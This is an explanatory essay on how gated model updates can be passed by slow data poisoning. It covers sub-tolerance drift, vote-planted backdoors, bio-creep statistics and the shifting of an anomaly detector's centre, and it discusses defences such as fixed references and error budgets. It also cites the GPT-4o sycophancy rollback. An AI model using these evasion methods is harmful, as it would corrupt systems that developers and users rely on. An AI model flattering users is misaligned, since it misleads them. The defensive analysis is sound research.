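# Evaluation-gated model updates and slow data poisoning

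## How gated updates work and how slow poisoning could pass them

Many AI systems are updated after their first release. The developer trains a new version, called a candidate update, partly on records of how people use the system, and replaces the current version with it if it passes a set of tests, called the gate. Data poisoning means deliberately supplying training data to make the trained model behave as the supplier wants. In slow poisoning, the supplier spreads that data over many update cycles so that no single update changes the model much. A gate that would stop one large harmful change might let through fifty small ones. Ordinary feedback from honest users might also add up to the same result without anyone intending it.

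### Frozen models and updated models

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process for a large language model as a linear sequence in which developers train the model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing fixes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output, so conversations with users do not change them. Developers do collect feedback and train new versions, but as a separate step with its own evaluation, so the model people use is still the one that evaluators tested.

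Continual learning removes that guarantee because the weights change while the model is serving users. Evaluators write a report on model M, but users then meet M′, and later M″. In the post's words, the evaluation "has a half-life". Safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests, is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later learning can overwrite it. Constant testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because test conversations can themselves enter the learning stream and teach the model to pass tests. The post distinguishes learning in the weights from chatbot memory and document retrieval, where an operator can delete the offending note, whereas nobody has a reliable way to delete a pattern from weights.

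The same worry exists in robotics. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim about a deployed system can stop being valid without any obvious failure, and that learning from field data may improve performance while weakening constraints that earlier tests had validated.

Gated updating sits between the two arrangements. The model learns from its users in batches, and each batch produces a candidate that must pass the gate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle as short as five hours at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. The practice also seems to be spreading to smaller firms. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, the startup Trajectory sells companies a way to retrain open models on feedback from their own products. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged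 in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still some way off, so the batched version is more pressing.

The argument that evaluations expire also applies to gated systems, but in a weaker form, because a test that the developer runs on every candidate cannot go stale between releases. Tests run only occasionally still can, and they tend to be the expensive ones. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it conducts red teaming (having people try to provoke harmful behaviour) for frontier models and for those that open up risky new product surfaces. A routine update to an existing model probably relies on older red-teaming results.

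### One update from start to finish

A cycle begins with the developer logging prompts, responses, and some sign of whether the user was satisfied, such as a thumbs-up or an edit the user kept. The developer then converts those signs into a training signal.

The developer should then quarantine the new data, keeping it apart from the training set until someone has checked it. This check can remove spam or bursts of near-identical votes, but it is a weak barrier against a careful attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that filtering can remove some poisoned samples but that detecting them in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

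Training comes next, followed by a second freeze. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) lets developers search freely among versions while experimenting, but requires them to submit exactly one unchangeable candidate to the release test. If the candidate fails, the old version stays in service. The developer does not keep adjusting the candidate against the same test data, because repeated adjustment would eventually produce a model that fits the test and little else.

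The release test has two main parts. Regression tests check that the candidate still does what earlier versions did correctly, and safety evaluations check whether it behaves harmfully or fails to refuse harmful requests. Both usually compare the candidate with a reference model. Both also need a tolerance, which is the largest drop in score the gate will accept, because scores vary slightly between versions for unimportant reasons and a gate with zero tolerance would block almost every candidate. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) gives a worked example for a small language model trained on problems it generates itself. A candidate must beat the current release on a paired statistical test, and its accuracy on the held-out tests of every earlier release may not drop by more than five percentage points. The gate counts any check that was not run as a failure.

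*Certifying Model Upgrades* has the gate check every predefined slice (a subset of inputs), even those that looked safe during development, because an update can bring a slice that was far from its threshold very close to it. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the whole configuration that users will get, including its stored memory and tool permissions, because those can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

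A candidate that passes goes first to a few users, in what engineers call a canary release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists ways to bound this stage, such as limiting the fraction of requests the candidate handles and the tools it may use. It also requires an explicit condition for stopping the release and someone with the authority to stop it. The candidate must not change during the canary, or the developer will be monitoring something other than what passed the tests.

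The cycle ends with full release, monitoring and, if necessary, rollback (restoring an earlier version). OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Over the next two days staff saw that it was flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger, and on 28 April they began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Cursor, at its fastest pace, could release nine more updates during two days of monitoring.

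Stacking stages helps against individual bad updates. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a staged pipeline for robot-like agents on batches of 42 candidates, 24 of them faulty. Six faulty candidates passed the first screen with scores of about 0.96, close to the threshold, and moved on to the sandbox and limited-deployment stages. In a separate comparison over six rounds of upgrades, the full pipeline activated no unsafe version, while upgrading without checks reached a 100 per cent unsafe rate by the fourth round. However, nobody in these experiments was trying to stay just inside the threshold round after round, and the six marginal candidates are the kind a slow poisoner would want to produce.

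Rollback is similarly weak against slow poisoning. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, it restores the previous release, from which the current one was trained. This works for an abrupt fault, but after thirty small harmful updates, the previous release already has nearly all of the damage. The data that caused it also remains in the store, available for the next training run.

Tighter gates delay useful updates as well as harmful ones, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey. It suggests strict gates for systems with high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read. Commercial pressure will mostly push towards looser gates.

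### What the adversary can and cannot do

NIST distinguishes several capabilities an attacker might have, including training data control (inserting or modifying some of the examples), model control (changing the parameters directly) and query access (sending the system inputs and reading its outputs). In slow poisoning, the adversary has query access, like any customer, and a small amount of control over training data, because the developer trains on customers' feedback. The adversary may run one account or a thousand, but has no access to the weights, the training code or the tests. They can still watch how the released model's behavior changes between versions, which gives them some idea of how their feedback is affecting it.

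*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could teach a model false information even when most of the training data came from other users. The attacker only chose prompts and voted on the responses, all of which the model wrote. The experiments used open models with about 7 billion parameters. With 2,000 training examples and a poison rate (the attacker's share of the data) of 10 per cent, the rate at which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal on multiple-choice questions rose from 5 to as much as 65 per cent. Its score on a general benchmark stayed at around 60 per cent, so a gate built on that benchmark would not have detected the attack.

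The number of poisoned examples also seemed to matter more than their share of the data, which counts against the dilution argument. In a version of the experiment with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of the false answer from 34 to 73 per cent. If that carries over to commercial systems, a larger user base gives less protection than one would think.

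The experiment has serious limitations. The false facts mostly failed to appear when the researchers asked open-ended questions. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, they appeared in only 16 per cent of answers. A bias towards insecure code carried over much better, appearing in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions at the usual 10 per cent poisoning rate. The models were also small by current standards, and commercial developers may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test. Most importantly, the experiment involved one round of training with no release gate. It suggests that the adversary's position is strong enough to take seriously, but does not establish whether many smaller doses would work against a developer who tests each update.

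### Three ways past every gate

In a hypothetical example, an online appliance shop uses a customer-service assistant that answers questions and decides small refund claims. Every week, the shop retrains the assistant on customers' votes and tests the candidate model against the previous release.

Slow poisoning could pass the gate if each update lowers a measured score by less than the tolerance. Suppose the assistant correctly declines 96 per cent of refund claims that break the shop's rules, and the gate accepts a loss of up to one percentage point from the previous version. A group of accounts votes up every lenient decision, and each weekly version loses 0.8 points. Every version passes, but after twenty weeks the assistant declines only 80 per cent of bad claims, so one in five succeeds instead of one in twenty-five. Medical statisticians call this pattern in drug trials bio-creep.

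The weakness lies in the moving reference. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of drift between consecutive versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person, and $D_{t,t+1}$ is the probability that the next version gives a different one. A request whose outcome differs after $n$ updates must have changed outcome at some step, so the total drift $D_{0,n}$ is at most the sum of the drifts at each step. It can reach that sum if the changes all run in one direction and fall on different requests, so twenty steps of 1 per cent can produce a drift of 20 per cent. The remedy is to also compare each candidate with a fixed old version and to limit the total loss.

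Comparing updates against a fixed reference doesn't help detect changes in behaviour that no test measures. Suppose a repair firm's friends vote up every response that mentions the firm. Over some months, the assistant starts recommending it to almost everyone with a broken dishwasher. The shop's tests cover refunds, warranty terms and rude language, and all the scores hold steady. *RADE*'s statistic would also miss the change, because the outcome type is "answer" before and after, and only the content differs. *RADE* acknowledges this limitation. The shop needs wider coverage, including reviews by people who read the conversations without a checklist.

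The GPT-4o update is a real example of this gap, though it involved one release and no attacker. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so a stricter tolerance on its existing tests would not have helped. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

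The remaining possibility is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The shop's assistant could handle every ordinary claim correctly but approve any refund when the customer's message includes a certain odd phrase. Its refund scores would not change, because no test contains the phrase. According to NIST, backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the later input. A customer could meet both requirements by voting this month and writing in next month. Additional ordinary test questions are unlikely to include the trigger. More promising defences are limiting how much any group of accounts can contribute to training, examining the model's internal workings, and treating the model as an untrusted component, so that a person has to approve large refunds whatever the assistant decides.

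### Drift with no attacker

None of the gates above depends on anyone's intentions, and honest feedback can also push a model in a harmful direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a thought experiment about a coding assistant called CodeBot, which refuses some requests that sound like hacking. Users push back, often saying they are security professionals who need the material for authorised testing. Many of them are telling the truth, and the rest are mostly annoyed developers with work to finish. If CodeBot updates on whatever leaves users satisfied, it picks up the pattern that pushback usually comes from legitimate users, and its threshold for refusing shifts over thousands of conversations. In a companion scenario, it absorbs knowledge of software exploits from researchers who discuss them for good reasons.

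The imagined CodeBot updates continuously, with no gate between updates. A weekly gate could still miss a gradual change in what the model refuses. If the gate compares refusals with last week's model, the model's threshold for refusing can shift a little each week and stay within the tolerance. If the tests contain only blunt harmful requests and never a polite user who pushes back, they won't measure the change. Honest feedback is much less likely to produce a backdoor, since tying a behaviour to one rare phrase takes some coordination.

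The scenario's value as evidence depends on its assumptions, and the post gives no rates. The GPT-4o case supports part of it. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. So sincere votes probably helped make a widely used model more sycophantic, but this happened within a single update, so the slow version of the scenario remains untested.

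The difference between malicious and unintended drift matters most when a developer is choosing a defence. An attacker who notices that lenient refunds have stopped getting through can try another behaviour or wait. Honest users don't adapt in this way, but there are far more of them, and a filter for suspicious accounts will not remove their influence, so the developer has to change how the training signal weighs their votes. Tests on the model itself apply in both cases, and so do limits on how far a model may drift from its evaluated version, one of the remedies the post sketches. It may be hard to tell afterwards which kind of drift has occurred. The shop would see only that its assistant had become more generous, and a patient fraud ring could leave much the same record as a few months of sympathetic voting.

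## The statistics of approving one update after another

The appliance shop's weekly gate accepts any new version of its assistant that scores no more than one percentage point below the previous version. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and they studied the effects of running such tests in succession before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. The theory covers only losses that show up in a measured score.

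### Non-inferiority testing and bio-creep

A non-inferiority trial compares a new treatment with an established one and asks whether the new one is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. Let $d$ be the true difference in performance (new minus old) and $\delta$ the margin. The trial starts from the presumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse,

$$H_0: d \le -\delta,$$

and succeeds only if the data make that presumption implausible. In practice, the statistician computes a confidence interval for $d$ and checks that its lower end lies above $-\delta$. A small trial gives a wide interval, so a shortage of data counts against the new treatment. A software gate can easily put the burden of proof the other way round, by looking for a statistically significant drop and passing the candidate if it finds none. A shortage of data then counts in the candidate's favour.

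According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, US and European regulatory guidance limits the margin to the narrower of two options. One preserves part of the established drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other is the smallest difference that clinicians would accept. Preserving half may be reasonable for a single trial, but if each new drug becomes the comparator for the next and keeps exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the third new drug has an eighth of the original effect.

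Beryl and Vach (2011) investigate this problem, known as bio-creep, in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, using the results of registered trials. The concern has some empirical support, since *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins* concluded from registered and published trials that the choice of margin does not protect against an average loss of effect. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine prevention, recommends tying the margin at least partly to the original comparison with placebo, which adds a fixed reference to a moving one.

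Insensitive tests make the problem worse. *Through the looking glass* points out that a superiority trial will probably fail if it cannot distinguish a good drug from a useless one. A non-inferiority trial with the same defect may succeed, because it is meant to show the absence of a difference. The European regulator has suggested adding a placebo group where possible, though giving patients a placebo is often unethical. A model developer could run a similar check fairly easily, by occasionally testing whether the gate rejects a deliberately weakened model.

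Anything that makes the two groups look alike has a similar effect. In *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority rises from a nominal 2.5 per cent to as much as 8–10 per cent if a tenth of the patients switch to the other group's treatment. Easy questions can similarly hide a change in a model. If every version refuses the same four-fifths of the harmful test requests, a ten-point drop in the refusal rate on the remaining fifth lowers the overall rate by only two points.

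### Six policies for automatic approval

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) brought the idea of bio-creep into machine learning with *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had historically approved only locked algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a protocol agreed beforehand, but did not specify what a good protocol would contain. Feng and colleagues used simulations to compare several possible protocols.

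Their simulated product is a classifier that decides whether a patient has some condition. It has two endpoints, or measures of performance: sensitivity, the share of affected patients it detects, and specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears. An update from model $f$ to model $f'$ is acceptable if no endpoint falls by more than its tolerance and at least one endpoint improves:

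$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f)-\epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for some } k.$$

Here $m_k$ is the value of endpoint $k$ and $\epsilon_k$ is the tolerance, which is 0.05 for both endpoints in the simulations. The tolerance allows trade-offs, such as a large gain in sensitivity for a small loss of specificity. Requiring an improvement excludes updates that make every endpoint slightly worse.

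The six policies differ mainly in the reference model they use:

- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Fixed** approves none, so the original model stays in service.
- **Reset** tests each candidate against the most recently approved version.
- **Baseline** tests each candidate against the original version.
- **BAC**, for "bad approval count", requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a window of time.
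- **BABR**, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more risk when the product has demonstrably improved.

Reset and Baseline run each test at the 5 per cent level, so a candidate that is truly unacceptable compared with the reference has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. Neither limits how these chances add up. BAC limits them with an error budget, setting the levels of its tests to sum to no more than 0.2 within a window of 15 time steps. A test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test has left the window. BAC compares each candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because of this ordering, comparing a candidate with many old versions uses no more of the budget than comparing it with one.

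BABR divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of benchmarks, where a benchmark is an approved version that proved superior to the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues considered dividing by the number of approvals, but a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable when compared with the other. The number of benchmarks is harder to inflate because each one must be superior to the one before it.

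### Why neither reference is enough alone

In the deterioration simulation, a developer submits proposals that are each acceptable compared with the current version but lead downwards. Each proposal is worse by half the tolerance (0.025) on one endpoint and better by a quarter of it (0.0125) on the other, and the endpoints swap roles every time. Over two updates, each endpoint changes by

$$-0.025 + 0.0125 = -0.0125.$$

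Reset approves this decline because every step satisfies its rule, and none of the test results are wrong. A larger test set would not help and would probably speed up the decline, because the hard part of getting a candidate approved is proving the gain of 0.0125, and more data makes small gains easier to prove.

Comparison with the original changes the result at the second update, when both endpoints are 0.0125 below their starting values, so neither has improved. At the third, one endpoint is down by 0.0375 and the other is back at its starting value, so again neither has improved. Only the first update is therefore acceptable compared with the original, and Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one update on average over 200 time steps. A gate that required only non-inferiority to the original would have been much weaker. It could have approved six updates, with a loss of 0.0375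 on both endpoints, before the seventh exceeded the tolerance.

Another simulation shows the weakness of Baseline. The proposals improve for 15 time steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Once the approved model is much better than the original, Baseline can approve a candidate that loses most of the gain, because the candidate is still acceptable compared with the original. Reset does well here because it rejects a model that is worse than the current version on both endpoints.

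The approval counts below exclude the original model, and the results are averages over 50 runs from Feng and colleagues. They omitted Blind from the deterioration results because it always ended with a useless classifier.

| Policy | Deterioration: updates approved | Deterioration: final sensitivity | Alternation: updates approved | Alternation: final sensitivity | Alternation: average sensitivity over time |
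|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blind | – | – | 98.0 | 0.711 | 0.762 |
| Fixed | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.749 | 0.766 |
| BAC | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| BABR | 0.9 | 0.777 | 1.9 | 0.799 | 0.787 |

Specificity changed in almost the same way. Reset lost about 0.07 on each endpoint, somewhat more than the roughly 0.055 expected from nine approvals by the arithmetic above, but the pattern is clear.

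BAC avoids both failures because its references include the original and every later improvement. The error budget adds little in the deterioration case, where Baseline did almost as well without one. But even a gate with the right references will eventually approve a bad candidate by luck if it runs enough tests, and BAC uses the error budget to limit how often that happens.

The protection slows useful progress. In a simulation where every proposal raised both endpoints by four points, average sensitivity over time was 0.753 under BAC, 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 under Blind, though all three finished at about 0.80.

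These results depend on generous assumptions. The models are simulated, the right endpoints are known, and the correct answers are available for every tested patient. The main results also assume a constant population. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the models change over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the original model. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), states that this type of error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A constant distribution seems unlikely for a general-purpose assistant whose users keep finding new things to ask.

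BAC tests candidate updates on monitoring data collected after release, and Feng and colleagues assume that this data represents the patient population. An adversary who slowly poisons the training data might also contribute to the monitoring data, and the test could then drift along with the model.

### What one comparison can detect

In the simulation, Reset approves the decline because its rule allows it. Slow drift can also pass a gate whose rule allows no loss, because small losses are hard to measure.

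Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful test requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points, so that after 25 updates it refuses 90 per cent. At each update, the developer tests the old version on 1,000 fresh requests and the new version on another 1,000. The gate blocks the update if a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level finds a drop, so it wrongly blocks 5 per cent of updates that leave the refusal rate unchanged.

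At the first update, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{1000}+\frac{0.948\times0.052}{1000}}\approx0.0098,$$

or about one percentage point. The observed drop has to exceed 1.645 standard errors, about 1.6 points, to trigger an alarm. The true drop is only a fifth of a standard error, so the statistical power is

$$\Pr(Z>1.645-0.203)\approx0.075,$$

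where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The power falls slightly, to 6.7 per cent by the last update, because scores vary more as the refusal rate moves away from 100 per cent. It averages about 7 per cent.

Over 25 updates, the chance of at least one alarm is about

$$1-(1-0.07)^{25}\approx0.84.$$

This is weaker protection than it sounds, because a model that isn't drifting also has a probability of $1-0.95^{25}\approx0.72$ of triggering at least one alarm. A developer who initially thought drift and no drift equally likely should put the probability of drift at only about 54 per cent after learning that there had been at least one alarm.

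Now suppose the developer compares the final version with the frozen original, again using 1,000 fresh requests for each. The difference is five points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the test detects the drop with a probability of 99.6 per cent. The test can also detect the decline earlier, with a probability of about 60 per cent after ten updates and 86 per cent after fifteen.

Comparing each version with a fixed reference works much better because the number of test requests needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Detecting a 0.2-point drop with 80 per cent power takes about 150,000 requests per version, whereas a five-point drop takes about 340. An adversary who splits a change into many steps makes each step much harder to detect, but gains nothing against a comparison with the starting point.

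Blocking only the flagged updates barely slows the drift. On average the gate blocks 1.8 of the 25 harmful updates and releases the rest, so the refusal rate ends at about 90.4 per cent instead of 90. An adversary could make up the difference with about two more update cycles. Like a rollback, blocking an update leaves the earlier losses in place, so after an alarm the developer would need to run a larger comparison with an old version.

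Reversing the burden of proof helps, but it also blocks many harmless updates. Suppose the gate instead requires evidence that the candidate is no more than one point worse than the old version, using the same 2,000 requests. The candidate would then have to score at least 0.6 points better than the old version to pass, and an unchanged model would fail nearly three times in four. With tests of this size, the developer must either block most harmless updates or accept a tolerance wide enough to let the drift through.

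Running both versions on the same requests reduces the number of requests needed, because those on which the versions agree no longer add noise. In the best case for detection, the update makes 0.2 per cent of answers worse and changes nothing else. A thousand shared requests would still be too few, because they would contain about two changed answers and a one-sided exact test needs at least five. About 3,400 would give 80 per cent power, far fewer than 150,000.

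Real updates are messier than this because they can fix some answers and break others. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a retrained image classifier with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. On 401 draws only the new version was right, and on 405 only the old version was, so 806 changed results produced a net loss of four correct answers. With that many changes in both directions, detecting a drop in accuracy of 0.2 percentage points would take about 50,000 items tested on both versions. Language models might have more or fewer changed results.

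### Error budgets across updates

A developer can reduce the overall chance of a false alarm from 72 to about 5 per cent by running each of the 25 tests at the 0.2 per cent level. This also reduces the chance of any alarm on the drifting model from 84 to about 8 per cent. The correction is mathematically sound, but it limits false alarms, whereas a safety gate should limit wrong approvals.

The basic method is simple. If test $k$ has a probability of at most $\alpha_k$ of wrongly approving its candidate, whatever happened in earlier tests, the probability of any wrong approval is at most the sum of the $\alpha_k$. The developer can keep the sum below a total budget $\delta$ even with no limit on the number of updates. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) does this by halving the allowance each time, so that

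$$\frac{\delta}{2}+\frac{\delta}{4}+\frac{\delta}{8}+\cdots=\delta.$$

Wu and colleagues suggest $\alpha_k=\delta/[k(k+1)]$, which also sums to $\delta$ but shrinks more slowly. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the tenth test gets an allowance of 0.045 per cent under this schedule and 0.005 per cent under halving.

Their framework is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. A candidate passes only if there is evidence that it is strictly better than the current version on a declared score, and that evidence must be valid however the candidate was chosen. If the score and the distribution of test items stay the same, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all approved updates are real improvements. The reference version still changes with each approval,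 but a series of real improvements cannot add up to a decline. This is probably the cleanest solution to bio-creep on a score the developer can measure.

One drawback is that neutral updates do not qualify. A developer who wants to add a language without changing the refusal rate would have to show that refusals had improved, or declare a different score and lose the guarantee for refusals. The shrinking allowance also makes useful updates harder to approve. In one of Wu and colleagues' synthetic settings, a test using up to 512 observations had 28.7 per cent power to detect a modest improvement at the 5 per cent level, but only 4.6 per cent at the tenth test's allowance. They calculated that no test at that allowance could exceed 14.6 per cent power with the same amount of data.

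The experiments give only partial support for a shared budget. In one, a program repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical solver. Approving changes after a quick screening let through at least one non-improving change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The gate with a shared budget let none through in 2,000 runs, but it used about nine times as many test comparisons. A gate that ran every confirmation test at the 5 per cent level, with no shared budget, also let none through and used slightly fewer comparisons than the budgeted gate.

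In simulations with synthetic updates, the budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong approval from 3–4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. Nearly all of the reduction was in approvals of updates that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. Final performance was also lower with the budget in all four settings, because the gate rejected more of the useful updates. In these experiments, the requirement to prove an improvement seems to have provided most of the protection.

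A gate that runs for years may also stop approving updates. Feng and colleagues noted that BAC with an infinite window uses up its budget and never regains any. Wu and colleagues later proved that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each test can be, the expected number of updates the gate will ever approve is finite. A developer can collect more evidence as time goes on or start a new budget, but a new budget ends the original lifetime guarantee. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts carry out a full review every couple of years and an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

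*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies error budgets to AI agents that edit their own instructions and tools while the underlying model stays frozen. "Anytime-valid" means that the developer can check the results after every observation and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without invalidating the test. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent's updates also change the data used to judge it, a situation close to that of a model that learns from its users. Sengupta also provides little evidence from practice, having left the gate for edits out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

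Wu and colleagues say that budget accounting cannot correct for a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator.

### Reusing the test set

The power calculation used 2,000 fresh requests for every gate, or 50,000 over 25 updates. Writing new harmful requests and judging the answers takes work, so developers have good reason to reuse old ones. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019), which presents a system for attaching probabilistic guarantees to release tests, treats the work of labelling test data as a practical problem. The same project's later overview, *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021), warns that showing developers the test results can lead them to overfit the model to those test items.

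Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (examples kept back for testing), each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. Their simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that showed the same correlation in the holdout set, and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63 per cent on both sets but about 50 per cent on fresh data.

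The holdout set failed because the analyst had already used it to choose the variables. Each accidental correlation was tiny, but the analyst kept those that favoured the classifier and discarded the others. This can happen even if the analyst never trains on the holdout set and acts in good faith.

The same thing can happen when a developer selects among candidate updates. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a true refusal rate of 94.8 per cent, and the developer picks the one with the highest score on 1,000 test requests. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will score about 95.9 per cent on average, which looks like an improvement on the original 95. The extra 1.1 points are luck, and they would hide the drift from more than five updates. Real candidates share much of their training and so make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect. A slow poisoner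 has no access to the test set, but the developer's selection could unintentionally hide some of the drift.

Comparing each update with a fixed reference doesn't solve this. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 modifications on the same 100 observations. The original model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer learned only whether each modification passed, and kept changing the model in any direction that did. The gate compared every candidate with the original at the 10 per cent level, but approved at least one inferior model in 75 per cent of runs. By the end it had certified a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

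An error budget can correct for this, but the standard correction is severe. When each candidate may depend on all earlier pass or fail results, there are $2^{15}-1=32{,}767$ possible candidates over 15 rounds of testing, and the standard Bonferroni correction divides the error allowance among all of them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues recovered much of the lost power by passing an approved candidate's allowance on to later tests and accounting for the similarity between candidates. In a simulation with mostly beneficial updates, the standard correction approved an average of two of 15 and their best method approved 5.5, though that method requires the developer to specify a hypothetical update plan in advance. In the simulation with the overfitting developer, all the corrected methods kept the chance of a wrong approval at the intended 10 per cent.

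Other methods limit what the developer learns from the test set. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the query against a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. A careful developer can therefore make a very large number of queries, because only those that reveal overfitting use up the budget.

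In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler mechanism for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Since a score between 0 and 1 can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, the contestant learns little about the test set. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the worst-case error grows roughly as $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Under the usual practice of showing every score, it grows as $\sqrt{k}$.

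The Ladder would suit a gate that requires a clear improvement from every update. It is less useful for a gate that tolerates small drops in score, because its guarantee covers only the best score so far, not how far a non-improving candidate has fallen. Thresholdout can check any candidate, but its guarantee assumes that the holdout data come from one unchanging distribution, and the settings for which the guarantee is proven require much more data than Dwork and colleagues used in their experiment.

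The risk from honest reuse can be overstated. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in submissions to a Kaggle competition, even though contestants had a strong incentive to climb the leaderboard. Still, a developer could use a reserved set for the important comparison, the one with the frozen original. It needs only 1,000 unused requests per version to detect a five-point drop almost every time, provided nobody has used those requests to choose a candidate.

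## Mathematical limits on a slow poisoner

Release tests measure how far a model has moved. Separate theoretical work concerns how far an adversary could move it if each poisoned example can have only a small effect. That distance depends less on the size of each step than on how the honest data affects the model in the meantime.

### A detector that follows its data

The clearest results concern a learner far simpler than a language model. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a program that flags unusual network traffic. It represents each request to a web server as a point in space and accepts the point as normal if it lies within a fixed distance $r$ of the centre, which is a running average of the points accepted so far. Because traffic changes over time, the program moves the centre slightly with each point it accepts, and it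 discards the rest.

This is a gate with a moving reference, applied to data instead of models. The adversary wants the program to accept a particular attack, a point $A$ outside the sphere. They can add their own data but cannot change anyone else's, and Kloft and Laskov assume that the adversary always knows where the centre is. The adversary's best move is to submit a point at the edge of the sphere on the side facing $A$. The centre shifts towards that point, so the next one can lie slightly closer to $A$.

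Kloft and Laskov measure the adversary's progress by the relative displacement

$$D_i=\frac{(c_i-c_0)\cdot a}{r},$$

where $c_0$ is the original centre, $c_i$ is the centre after $i$ new points, and $a$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from $c_0$ towards $A$. Movement in other directions doesn't count. A displacement of 1 means that the centre has moved one radius towards the attack. An attack point 1.5 radii from the original centre needs a displacement of 0.5.

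Suppose the adversary supplies all the new data. If the program has a fixed memory of $n$ points, each new point has a weight of $1/n$, and the best attack achieves

$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}.$$

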